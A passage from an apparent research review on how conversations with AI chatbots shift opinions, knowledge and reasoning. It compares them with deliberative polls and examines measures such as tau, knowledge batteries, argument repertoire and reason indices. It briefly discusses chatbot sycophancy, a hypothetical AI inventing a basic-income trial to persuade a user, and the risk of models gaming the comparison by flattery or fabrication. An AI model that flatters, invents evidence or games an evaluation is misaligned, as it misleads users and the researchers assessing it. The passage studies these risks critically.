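Tau can fall without anyone reconsidering anything. If all the participants were Converse's coin-tossers and picked numbers at random, it would be close to 0. Goyal and colleagues therefore compared deliberators with controls in two online polls that Stanford ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook. The first, in 2022, dealt with bullying and safety in virtual spaces and involved 6,342 deliberators in 32 countries. The second, in 2023, dealt with AI chatbots and had 1,529. On a typical question, these were the results:

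| Poll | Tau, deliberators | Tau, controls | Questions on which deliberators mixed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 of 71 (97%) |
| 2023 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 of 44 (93%) |

The difference is very consistent but not large. The share of pairs that swap places is (1 − tau)/2, so in the 2022 poll about 35 per cent of pairs swapped in the control group and 38 per cent among the deliberators. Most of the reshuffling happened without deliberation. Deliberation may also have made some people less sure of their views and therefore more erratic, which would lower tau as well. A third survey some weeks later would help distinguish rethinking from noise, because only a new order that came from rethinking should persist.

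Goyal and colleagues also studied the transcripts of a third event, in which 617 people from 38 American colleges and universities discussed eight proposals, including one to give $1,000 a month to everyone over 18. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated 6,232 statements. Opinion shifted further toward a proposal in groups where people spoke up for it, even among members who said nothing about it. The link was stronger where speakers supported their points with examples or anecdotes. The number of new ideas they introduced made no detectable difference.

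The event had no control group, and the groups that spoke favourably of a proposal may have been coming to support it anyway. Still, the result agrees with Westwood's. It is harder to reconcile with the experiments in which an AI was more persuasive when it made more claims. Perhaps people in a discussion respond to a few well-supported points, while a chatbot can persuade by making many claims. But a claim can be factual without being new to the listener, so the two measures don't directly conflict.

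Researchers could calculate tau for any AI experiment that records each person's rating before and after the conversation. It would be especially informative when a chatbot argues for the same position with everyone, because a 12-point average effect could mean that nearly everyone moved up a little together, or that a minority were persuaded and overtook people who had initially supported the position more strongly. The researchers would need a control group that gave its two ratings the same length of time apart.

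### The same proposals, discussed with an AI

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 36 were about how AI chatbots should behave. Others concerned climate policy and voting rules, and some came from the Dallas event, including the savings bond for newborns and cash grants of $1,000 a month for every adult.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated a handful of proposals on one topic and then exchanged between two and ten messages with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed the proposals, while the rest, the control group, discussed travel. Afterwards everyone rated the proposals again.

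This experiment differs from most of those described so far because nobody told the models to persuade. Their only instruction in the main condition was not to reveal which model they were, so Tom would have had no assigned position to agree with. Participants were invited to explore their own views and to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. They talked for about ten minutes on average, and 72 per cent called the conversation enjoyable.

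About 44 per cent of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include random changes.

In their main test, Hewitt and colleagues compared how far each proposal's average rating moved after the AI conversations with how far it had moved in the original deliberative poll. The two shifts were positively associated, meaning that support tended to move in the same direction when people discussed a proposal with an AI as it had when other citizens deliberated. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and those about chatbots (*p* = 0.01), and it held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion.

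The travel group showed no sign of such an association (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26). This matters most for the questions about chatbots, since using one for ten minutes might itself change what people want from it. However, the travel group was only a third as large as the other, so its averages were noisier and a weak association could have been missed. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be more convincing than a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other.

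The six models seemed to move opinions in much the same way, although participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others and liked DeepSeek's model best.

### The parties did not move closer together

In other respects, the AI conversations did not resemble deliberation. The table shows how the spread of ratings and the gap between Democrats and Republicans changed, in points on the same scale.

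| | Deliberative polls | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ratings (SD), political questions | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Spread of ratings (SD), questions about chatbots | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Average gap between the parties | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Opinions spread out slightly after people talked to an AI, whereas the deliberative polls had brought them closer together. Hewitt and colleagues can't say that the AI caused the increase, because the difference from the travel group was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). The tiny change in the party gap could easily be chance. So there is no good evidence here that the conversations polarised people, only that they didn't bring opinions closer together as deliberation had.

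Even that contrast is less clear for the spread than for the parties. Goyal and colleagues found that opinions converge somewhat when people answer the same questions twice with no deliberation in between. In the control groups of the two Meta polls, the variance (the square of the SD) fell by about 6 or 7 per cent on a typical question. If the SD of a typical question is 3 points, a 6.8 per cent fall in variance lowers it by

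3 × (1 − √0.932) ≈ 0.10 points.

Most of the 0.13-point narrowing in the deliberative polls might therefore have happened without deliberation. Deliberation also doesn't reliably narrow opinion, since people who understand an issue better sometimes discover that they disagree about it. In the 2022 poll, the variance rose on 28 of the 71 questions among deliberators, compared with 2 in the control group.

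The party gap is harder to explain away, at least for the proposals from Dallas, because the control group there barely changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the cause could be sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A Republican in a group of 13 strangers will probably meet someone who disagrees with him. A chatbot may praise his argument and also praise a Democrat's argument for the opposite view.

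They did not test this explanation, and some of their results suggest it is at most partly right. The shifts within each party and among people with different starting opinions still tended to follow those of the deliberative polls. If the models had simply agreed with everyone, supporters of a proposal would have become keener and opponents more hostile. The models must therefore have done more than echo their users, though they may have softened arguments that a particular user would have disliked.

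There are other possible explanations. Members of a discussion group all hear the same arguments, whereas AI conversations vary, and people who hear different arguments are more likely to reach different opinions. Fishkin and colleagues also attribute part of the warmer feelings between the parties to contact itself, since people tend to think better of opponents they have worked with as equals. A chatbot can present the other side's case, but the user hasn't met anyone who believes it. Ten minutes may also be too short to have the same effect. To isolate the effect of sycophancy, researchers could randomly instruct some of the models to raise the best objection to whatever the user says, and keep everything else the same.

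### Moving the same way for different reasons

Hewitt and colleagues caution that an AI may shape beliefs through "very different cognitive or conversational pathways" from those of a deliberative poll, even when the results match.

For example, suppose support for the savings bond for newborns falls by two points after both a deliberative poll and an AI conversation. The poll's participants may have asked an expert what the bond would cost, argued about whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and decided that it would. The person who talked to the AI may have read that many economists doubt the policy, and lowered her rating because she assumed they know best. An AI trained on text will tend to repeat what experts have written, and deliberative polls put experts in front of people. Someone who defers to experts will therefore usually move in the same direction as someone who has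 followed their arguments.

The comparison also uses averages for whole groups, which can match even if different kinds of people moved or they moved for different reasons. To learn those reasons, researchers have to ask for them, as they do when they count the considerations people can give for each side.

A second gap in the inference is that nobody has yet established how deliberative polls change minds, so even if an AI worked in the same way, that would explain little. A match does show that conversations with the AI move opinion in the same direction as a respected procedure. That is useful to know about a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and shifts in the opposite direction would be worrying.

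### Is a deliberative poll a fair standard?

The standard is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on the answers. A conservative and a socialist are unlikely to agree on which way an AI should move opinion about a wealth tax, but both might accept that citizens who have heard each side and questioned the experts are in a good position to judge.

However, the procedure isn't fully neutral, because organisers decide which proposals people discuss and which experts they hear. In *What Would Dahl Say?*, O’Flynn and Sood assess deliberative polls against the political theorist Robert Dahl's five criteria for a democratic process, which include citizens' control of the agenda. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has asked why people who took no part should feel represented by the results. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2025) reply that the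 results show what the whole public would think under good conditions, but concede that researchers must keep examining whether the conditions are good.

Hewitt and colleagues add that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and that all their data come from the United States. The standard also goes out of date. They left out immigration, the subject on which the parties in Dallas had moved together most consistently, because too much had changed since the last poll on it. It remains unknown whether an AI would have had a similar effect on views about immigration.

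Hewitt and colleagues advise companies against training a model to score well on this comparison. A model could learn to produce the approved shifts by flattering people or making things up, and its average ratings would look just as good. An AI could also score worse for informing people better, if it told them something important that the briefing had omitted and their opinions then moved against the result of the poll. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and being especially suspicious when the shift would profit the company that made the model.

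## Do people know more after talking to an AI?

Flattery or invented evidence could produce the same average shifts in opinion as a deliberative poll. Researchers can detect some of these cases by testing people's knowledge as well as asking their opinions. In their account of the first deliberative poll, Luskin and colleagues argued that changes of opinion should come from learning and reflection, since people may instead have answered at random or given in to the group. Someone who turns against longer prison sentences because they learned how many people Britain already imprisons can defend their new view with that fact.

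Hewitt and colleagues propose deliberative polls as a standard for AI, partly on the grounds that opinion changes in such polls reflect some gain in knowledge. But for the people who talked to an AI, they measured attitudes and chatbot ratings, so their results can't show whether those people learned anything.

Asking people whether they learned something is an unreliable way to find out. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps voters compare parties. Users typically gave 5 out of 7 when asked if they now understood the political landscape better. The odds of reporting a larger gain were more than twice as high for daily chatbot users as for people who rarely or never used one. The daily users may have learned more, or they may just like chatbots. In the British persuasion experiments, people felt as well informed after reading inaccurate claims as after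 reading accurate ones.

### Eight questions about prisons and Parliament

Researchers call a set of factual questions a knowledge battery. The one used in Manchester in 1994 had eight true-or-false statements, four on the legal system and four on British politics in general. Each right answer scored 1, and wrong or "don't know" answers scored 0.

| Statement | Right answer | Correct before | Correct after |
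|---|---|---|---|
| Courts can sentence a murderer to death | False | 85% | 80% |
| Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe | True | 50% | 80% |
| Britain has more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined | True | 20% | 58% |
| A local magistrate's court can hold a jury trial | False | 58% | 68% |
| There are about 100 members of parliament | False | 69% | 67% |
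| General elections are at most four years apart | False | 27% | 25% |
| Britain uses proportional representation | False | 55% | 55% |
| Nobody can be on the electoral register in two places | False | 18% | 14% |

The average score on the legal questions rose from 53 to 71 per cent. Luskin and colleagues dropped the last political statement because it was a trick question. People can register in two places but can't vote in both at the same election. On the other three political statements, the average stayed at about 50 per cent. The political questions are a useful check because people who had just become more practised at the test, or were trying harder, should have done better on both subjects.

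*How deliberation makes better citizens* (Hansen and Normann Andersen, 2007) reports that knowledge also rose among 364 Danes who discussed whether to adopt the euro. Participants became better at forming reasoned opinions, though some dominated the discussions.

It is harder to tell what they learned from. openDemocracy's *On knowledge and democracy* reports that participants in a 2007 EU-wide poll gained less knowledge than average on some subjects they had discussed in detail. About 58 per cent of them had some university education, compared with 37 per cent of the original sample. The article raises the possibility that they had started reading before they arrived. If they had, some of their gains came from being invited rather than from the discussions.

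### Guesses and "don't know"

Someone who knows nothing can get half of a true-or-false test right by guessing. This matters mainly because people may guess more often after a conversation than before it, which can raise their scores even if they have learned nothing.

Suppose 100 people answer one such question, and 40 of them know the answer. Of the other 60, 20 choose "don't know" and 40 guess, so 20 guess right and 20 guess wrong. The score is 60 per cent. They then have a conversation that teaches them nothing but makes them feel well informed. Now all 60 guess, 30 of them correctly, and the score rises to 70 per cent. The usual correction is

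number who know = right answers − wrong answers / (options − 1).

With two options, this is right minus wrong. It gives 60 − 20 = 40 before the conversation and 70 − 30 = 40 after it, so the apparent gain disappears.

The correction assumes that guesses split evenly, but many people lean toward "true". If 70 per cent of the 60 guessers answer "true", a true statement gets 82 right answers and 18 wrong ones, for a corrected score of 64. A false statement gets 58 right and 42 wrong, for a score of 16. The two scores average 40, the number of people who know the answer, which is why a good battery has as many false statements as true ones.

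The two largest gains in the Manchester battery were on its only two true statements. Participants who switched from "don't know" to an automatic "true" would have produced some of that pattern, but they are unlikely to have produced a rise of 38 points. Scores also improved on the jury question, where the answer was "false". Subtracting wrong answers made very little difference to Luskin and colleagues' later analysis of who had changed their minds.

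A wrong answer can also come from a false belief, but the correction for guessing counts it as an unlucky guess. Asking people how sure they are helps to separate false beliefs from guesses.

### Seeing the questions in advance

Anyone who has just failed to answer a question may look up the answer or notice it when it comes up later. A control group removes this effect only if it answers the same questions equally often. In Sanders's data from the 2009 European poll, participants answered the same knowledge questions four times, while the control group answered them twice. By the last survey, the groups differed in how often they had practised the questions as well as in whether they had deliberated.

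As with attitude questions, researchers can avoid this by asking a random half of the participants only after the conversation. They can also write two equally hard sets of questions and have half the participants take the first set before and the second after, while the others do the reverse.

Questions can also match the material too closely. Suppose the AI tells Greta that a basic income is "unconditional", and the test asks whether a basic income is unconditional. She can answer correctly by remembering the word, just as she picked up "cautious support". If the test asked whether someone who turns down a job would still be paid, she would have to know what the word means. Researchers can check every question against a printed briefing, but participants who talk to an AI each read something different, so a fixed set of questions will closely match some conversations and cover nothing discussed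 in others.

### AI against a search engine

The largest test of political knowledge after AI conversations comes from Britain. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 adults after the July 2024 general election. They estimated that up to 13 per cent of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the weeks before the election.

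They then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people and four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. For each topic, participants rated eight true and eight false statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). They researched two randomly chosen topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated all the statements again.

This design deals with several of the problems above. An unsure participant can choose the middle of the scale instead of guessing. A general drift toward agreeing would raise the ratings of true and false statements alike, so Luettgau and colleagues measured how much the gap between the two widened. The two topics a participant didn't research show the effect of answering twice on its own.

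Research widened the gap by 0.26 in the units of the study's statistical model, with a plausible range of 0.19 to 0.32. The average changes on the seven-point scale were small, under 0.2 points. The difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02, and chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users. The UK's AI Security Institute, where most of the researchers worked, concludes that chatbots left people better informed.

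That is a fair reading of the comparison with doing no research, but the evidence that chatbots and search taught people equally well is weaker. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.05 as negligible, but the plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, which includes differences they would have considered meaningful. Chatbots could have taught people anywhere from about a third less than search did to about 50% more.

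Some of the marking is debatable too. The researchers counted "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables" as true, which is about right for electricity but far too high for energy overall. They counted as false a statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had little effect on death rates, although some researchers have claimed this. A careful participant would therefore lose marks on both statements. Luskin and colleagues kept their more arguable statements, such as whether prison hardens criminals, out of the knowledge score. Everyone in the British trial took the same test, so poor items distort the estimate of how much people learned more than they distort the comparison between chatbots and search.

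In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a position or to flatter the user. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned. But the persuasive version was also instructed to use only accurate information. The trial therefore doesn't show what happens when a model starts to run out of good evidence, as the most persuasive models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues seem to have done.

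### Shallower knowledge from summaries

Other experiments seem to contradict the British result. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), the marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about a practical subject from an AI or from ordinary web links and then wrote advice for a friend.

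*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first few experiments. In one, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice on it. The ChatGPT group spent less time learning, said they had learned less and put less thought into their advice. Across the experiments, advice from AI users was shorter and more generic and contained fewer facts. A separate group of 1,501 readers, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, found the AI users' advice less helpful and were less willing to follow it.

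Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people identical facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a single summary, to test whether the AI had just offered less varied information. People who read the summary still wrote poorer advice. The same thing happened when everyone used Google but only some got its AI Overview, a summary of the search results. Melumad's explanation, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, is that people who use links have to interpret several sources and fit them together themselves, which gives them a deeper and more original picture of the subject. Adding links to the summary didn't help. Only around a quarter of the roughly 800 people in that experiment clicked on one, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*.

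Both sets of results can be right, because the two teams tested different things. Judging whether a statement is true is easier than recalling and organising what one has learned. Suppose Ruth asks an AI about a basic income while her sister reads five websites. Both may correctly reject the claim that the payment stops when someone finds work. But if each has to write a page about how the policy would affect their family, the sister may have much more to say.

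The participants also had different aims. Luettgau and colleagues' participants had seen the statements before they began, so they could look for those particular facts, which a chatbot is good at finding. Melumad and Yun's participants had to decide for themselves what mattered. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that the researchers limited their conclusion to knowledge of how to do things, such as growing vegetables.

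The written advice may not be a good measure of what people know, however. Someone who knows a lot may write only three lines to save effort, and Hedrih notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People who had put little effort into learning may also have put little into writing. A factual test after the writing would show whether they had forgotten the missing facts or just left them out.

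It's also unclear whether the finding carries over to politics. In two experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned Americans to use ChatGPT, Google or neither. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help. They did about as well as Google users on most measures, but their comprehension was better. If AI generally made learning shallower, their comprehension should have been worse.

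In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher had Californians answer questions about the November 2024 ballot measures using either a chatbot built on the official voter guide or the digital guide itself. Chatbot users did better on in-depth questions and were less overconfident. But they used the chatbot to find the answers, so this is closer to an open-book exam than to a test of what they would know in the polling booth.

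*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) examined how people's political knowledge and confidence changed during chatbot conversations. It concluded that users' engagement and how capable they felt in politics mattered more than the model's explanations. This fits Melumad's account that people learn less when the AI does the work for them.

### Do the people who learn most change most?

If learning drives opinion change, people who learn the most should change their minds the most. To test this, Luskin and colleagues measured learning by each person's final score rather than the gain. They thought gains were misleading because someone who gets all seven usable questions right at the start can't improve, even though well-informed people usually learn the most from new material.

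On four of five policy areas, including punishment and police powers, people with higher final scores moved further in the same direction as the group as a whole. Someone with seven right answers moved about 7 to 10 per cent of the scale further than someone with none. Scores were not linked to movement on the fifth area, which covered social causes of crime such as poor discipline in schools.

But scores from before the weekend predicted the changes just as well, as Luskin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. So they found that well-informed people changed most. Those people may have learned the most in Manchester, as the researchers assume, or they may just have followed the arguments more closely. Westwood's study of the 2004 online poll did measure learning, and found that it didn't predict change.

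Sanders sets out two theories of how knowledge affects opinion. In the first, associated with the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, knowledge makes people more tolerant and cosmopolitan, so those who learn should move in the same direction. In the second, which comes from Zaller's work, knowledge strengthens the views people already hold. Supporters of immigration who learn more become more supportive and opponents become more hostile, so the average seems not to change. Sanders didn't find knowledge a satisfactory explanation for the changes in the European poll, but under the second theory the average link between knowledge and opinion would be weak even if the facts had influenced nearly everyone.

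In the British trial, learning and opinion change occurred together. People who researched a topic came to agree more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, by 0.23 in the model's units, and the shift was almost the same with a chatbot as with a search engine. The facts may have changed their opinions, since both groups could find much the same facts. But these are group averages, and the people who learned may not be the ones whose opinions changed. To find out whether learning causes the change, researchers would have to randomly vary how much people learn, for example by having an AI make the same case to everyone but give the supporting facts to only half of them.

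### Facts without a new opinion, and a new opinion without facts

Luettgau and colleagues tested people right after they finished their research, so the study can't show how much they remembered later. *The calculator analogy*, an essay on using language models well, notes that the technology is too new for long-term studies of its effect on learning. In Manchester, participants' general political knowledge was about the same at the end of the weekend but significantly higher ten months later. Luskin and colleagues suggest that the event prompted people to learn more, but without a control group they can't rule out that ordinary news coverage caused the increase.

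A delayed knowledge test would be especially useful after a persuasive conversation, because more than half of the effect on policy attitudes can disappear within a month. If Omar still knew the facts the AI had told him about carers but his rating had gone back to 40, he would only have stopped thinking about them. If he had also forgotten the facts, the AI would have to teach him again.

People can also have good reasons to keep an opinion after learning new facts. After the Manchester weekend, participants knew far more about how many people Britain imprisons, and their support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.7 to 3.2 on a five-point scale. Average support for the death penalty stayed at 3.8, which is reasonable because the number of prisoners has little bearing on whether a murderer deserves to die.

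The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose an AI tells Ruth that nobody stopped working during a basic income trial in a certain town, and this moves her from 40 to 55. The trial never took place. If the battery doesn't ask about the trial, her knowledge score stays the same, and she looks like someone who changed her answer without learning anything. If it does, her wrong answer lowers her score, even though the false claim is what persuaded her. To detect this, researchers have to check the transcript for claims the AI made up, ask about those claims, and record belief in them separately from "don't know".

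## Can people give better reasons afterwards?

To find out whether people can connect what they know to a conclusion, researchers have to ask for reasons and find a way to score the answers. Factual tests don't measure this, because a person may know that a basic income has no conditions attached and roughly what it would cost, and still be unable to say why anyone should want one.

Researchers can start by asking people why the AI persuaded them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories, participants whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned the facts, evidence and logic that the AI had tailored to them. Far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. Among those whose belief fell by 20 points or less, 22 per cent criticised the AI, compared with 6 per cent of those whose belief fell further.

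This is some evidence that people don't just defer to a machine that seems knowledgeable. But someone can say the AI gave them good evidence without remembering any of it. Asking people to defend their opinion is harder for them and more informative.

### Counting reasons on both sides

*Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality* (Cappella, Price and Nir, 2002) introduced the most widely known way of scoring such answers, during research on the 2000 American presidential campaign. People said whether they felt favourable or unfavourable toward each of the two main parties, then wrote down why they felt that way and why others might feel the opposite. Argument repertoire is the number of relevant reasons they gave for each side.

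The Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire* defines a relevant reason as one that people in public debate recognise as plausible. Knowing some Republicans, for example, is not a relevant reason for liking their party. Coders must also decide when two sentences give the same reason, so that nobody scores twice for repeating themselves.

Suppose Omar answers two such questions about a basic income before and after his conversation with the AI:

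| | Before (rating 40) | After (rating 55) |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you hold your view? | "It would cost far too much. We can't afford it. People would stop working. And I don't trust the people behind it." | "It would help carers, who do so much. And it would give people between jobs time to find the right one." |
| Why might others disagree? | "Some people are really poor." | "It's expensive, some people would stop working, and landlords might put rents up." |
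| Reasons for own view | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons for opposing view | 1 | 3 |

In Omar's first answer, cost and idleness each earn a point. "We can't afford it" repeats the point about cost, and his distrust of the campaigners isn't a reason about the policy. His total rises from 3 to 5, as he goes from one reason for the policy to two, and from two against it to three. If the reasons are instead scored by whether they support his current view, the whole gain seems to be in understanding the other side, because Omar has changed sides and his old reasons now count as opposing ones. Researchers should score the answers both ways whenever people cross the middle of the scale.

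Omar also left out poverty the second time, although he had almost certainly not forgotten about it. A list of reasons is a sample of what comes to mind, as a survey answer is in Zaller and Feldman's theory, so his higher score may fade too.

Cappella and colleagues found that the measure was reliable, meaning that it gives consistent scores, and that it had construct validity, meaning that it was related to other things as expected. People with high scores were better educated, knew more about politics, followed the news more closely and talked about politics more. They were also more likely to join online discussion groups during the campaign and to speak up in them.

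People who had taken part in the discussions tended to have more reasons on the issues they had discussed. This finding is the most relevant to AI conversations, but it is hard to interpret because people who already had many reasons were more likely to take part.

In a companion paper from the same year, Price, Cappella and Nir reported that people whose conversations included more disagreement could give more reasons, especially for the opposing view. This was survey evidence, so another explanation may be that people who understand their opponents are more willing to talk to them. If disagreement does have this effect, a chatbot that argues with people should raise their opposing score even when it doesn't change their minds, and one that flatters them should have little effect on it.

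### What a longer list can mean

Argument repertoire builds on the work of the psychologist Deanna Kuhn, who interviewed people face to face. The people she rated highest could offer several explanations with real evidence, name the objections to their own view and answer them. Cappella and colleagues dropped most of these criteria because they needed a measure that would work in a survey, which has no room for the series of probing questions Kuhn used to draw out even a little evidence.

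So their measure doesn't test people's evidence or whether their reasons fit together. They also chose not to judge accuracy. If someone liked the Republicans because the party's policies favoured the poor over the rich, that counted, since the person might believe that wealth trickles down. This is sensible for opinions about parties, but after a persuasive conversation it would give Ruth a point for the basic income trial that the AI invented.

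A recited reason also scores as much as one that a person has thought through. "It would help carers" gets one point whether Ruth can explain how the money would let her neighbour work fewer paid hours or is only repeating a sentence she read in the chat window a minute ago. The score can fall when someone's thinking improves. If a man drops one of his three reasons because he learns it was false, his score goes from 3 to 2.

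Fluent writers also have an advantage, and according to the wiki, people who enjoy debating may too. Random assignment balances these differences across groups on average, but the conversation itself can still make people more willing to write. Someone who has just typed seven messages about a basic income is readier to write about it than someone who has been chatting about dogs.

How much people write is easy to change. Menon, Zhang and Perrault (2020), in *Nudge for Deliberativeness*, asked 80 people in Singapore, nearly all students, to reply to a post about immigration. Some had a bar under the text box that showed their word count rising toward 400. The bar significantly improved the replies' scores, which were based on the number of arguments and on respect for other people's arguments. Asking people whether they would like a response to their comment made them write less. Scores improved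 even though nobody had taught the participants anything about immigration, so redesigning the answer box between two surveys could produce a gain or hide one.

### Arguments people saw and arguments they used

Experiments that measure people's argument repertoire before and after a conversation with an AI are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from studies that count the arguments people write or say while an AI is available.

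*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote essays with access to a language model at different stages. The researchers counted the valid arguments in each essay and checked how many also appeared in the model's replies. People who could use the model from the start saw more valid arguments, and more of the arguments in their essays matched the model's. But when they had enough time, their essays did not contain more arguments overall. People who lost access partway through seemed to gain little from their remaining time alone, although they had as much time alone as people who got the model only at the end.

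In one condition, late access to the model's arguments made the essays of 15 of 48 people more balanced. Eight of the 15 had argued only against the proposal and then added about two arguments in favour each, all of which the model had also given. This counts as an improvement in argument repertoire, but the model's replies may still have been on the screen. The result is therefore weak evidence that these people could have given the same reasons a day later, or that they thought the reasons were good.

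Group discussions show a similar pattern. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two experiments with a bot that added missing arguments to a group chat. Participants voiced more distinct arguments when the bot was present. With a bot openly labelled as an AI moderator, groups averaged 16.6 distinct arguments, an increase of 8 per cent, or little more than one extra argument per group. Participants also felt they had seen more new arguments. The counts are for whole groups, so they don't show how many members could have repeated the extra argument afterwards.

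### How well people argue with one another

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Westwood's coders used in part, deals with one of the gaps in argument repertoire, because coders judge whether a reason is connected to what the speaker wants. Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published it in 2003, with a scale for justification that runs from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the speaker does | Example |
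|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no reason | "We should have a basic income." |
| 1 | Gives a reason but doesn't link it to the policy | "We should have a basic income. Carers work so hard." |
| 2 | Gives one complete justification | "A basic income would help carers, because they could cut their paid hours." |
| 3 | Gives at least two complete justifications | The same, plus "and people who lose a job wouldn't have to take the first one they're offered." |

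Other scales cover whether speakers appeal to the common good, whether they look for a compromise, and how they treat the affected groups, other people's demands, and counterarguments.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used the index to score people after a conversation with an AI. They assigned each of 1,173 Americans one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, and gave everyone a short, neutral briefing. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might see the policy. The chatbot was instructed not to argue for any position. Others wrote answers to much the same questions on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

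Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher per message than the control groups, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.39. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations, so about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored higher than the typical control group. Writing alone made no detectable difference. Nearly all the benefit came in groups whose members disagreed.

Whether people gave better reasons is much less certain. On the justification scale, the chatbot groups scored 0.06 points out of 3 higher than the control groups, which could be chance. They scored 0.07 points higher than the people who had written alone, which is statistically significant on its own. But this was the only significant result among the 21 comparisons of this kind that Li and colleagues made (seven scales and three pairs of conditions), and at the usual threshold about one in 20 will come out significant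 by luck.

The scoring may also have been biased, because Li and colleagues used the same model, Google's Gemma, to run the chatbot and to score the discussions. If participants had picked up the chatbot's phrasing, as Greta picked up "cautious support", Gemma might have favored that phrasing and rated them too generously. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88. Human raters scored 108 of the messages, and their totals correlated at 0.70 with Gemma's. That agreement supports the index as a whole, but 108 messages are too few to show whether human raters would have found the same advantage.

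By the end, participants' opinions had moved by about the same amount in all three conditions, roughly three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale. If the improvement in the discussions is real, people can get better at arguing without changing their minds any more than they would have anyway.

### Whether reasons fit conclusions

Neither measure tests whether people's reasons are consistent with their conclusions. Someone could give five excellent reasons for a basic income and then rank it last. The political scientists Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri developed the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) to test for this consistency in a group. It assumes that the more similarly two people see the considerations, the more similar their preferences should be, so the group doesn't have to agree.

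Participants rate a list of statements about the issue, typically 20 to 40, and rank a few policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are. They use Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which is 1 when two people put everything in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a formula that amounts to

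DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ for considerations − ρ for policies|,

where the average covers every pair in the group. A group whose reasons and conclusions match perfectly scores 1.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo rate four statements from 1 (agree least) to 4 (agree most), and rank three policies from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers deserve more support | 4 | 4 | 1 |
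| A basic income would cut poverty | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| It would cost too much | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| People would stop working | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| *Rank:* basic income | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| *Rank:* higher benefits for the unemployed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *Rank:* no change | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Ben sees the issue almost exactly as Ana does, but he ranks a basic income last, as Cleo does. After a discussion, only Ben changes anything. He moves a basic income up to second place and "no change" down to third.

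| Pair | ρ, considerations | ρ, policies before | Gap before | ρ, policies after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ana and Cleo | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben and Cleo | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

The average gap falls from 0.87 to 0.2, so the DRI rises from −0.73 to 0.6. Ana and Cleo still disagree about everything, but this doesn't lower the score because their opposite conclusions follow from opposite views of the considerations.

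The DRI can't distinguish Ben's change from a less admirable one, in which he keeps his original ranking and changes his reasons to suit it. If he had done that by re-rating the four statements as 1, 3, 4 and 2, the DRI would have risen even further, to 0.87. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to check whether his ranking or his ratings changed.

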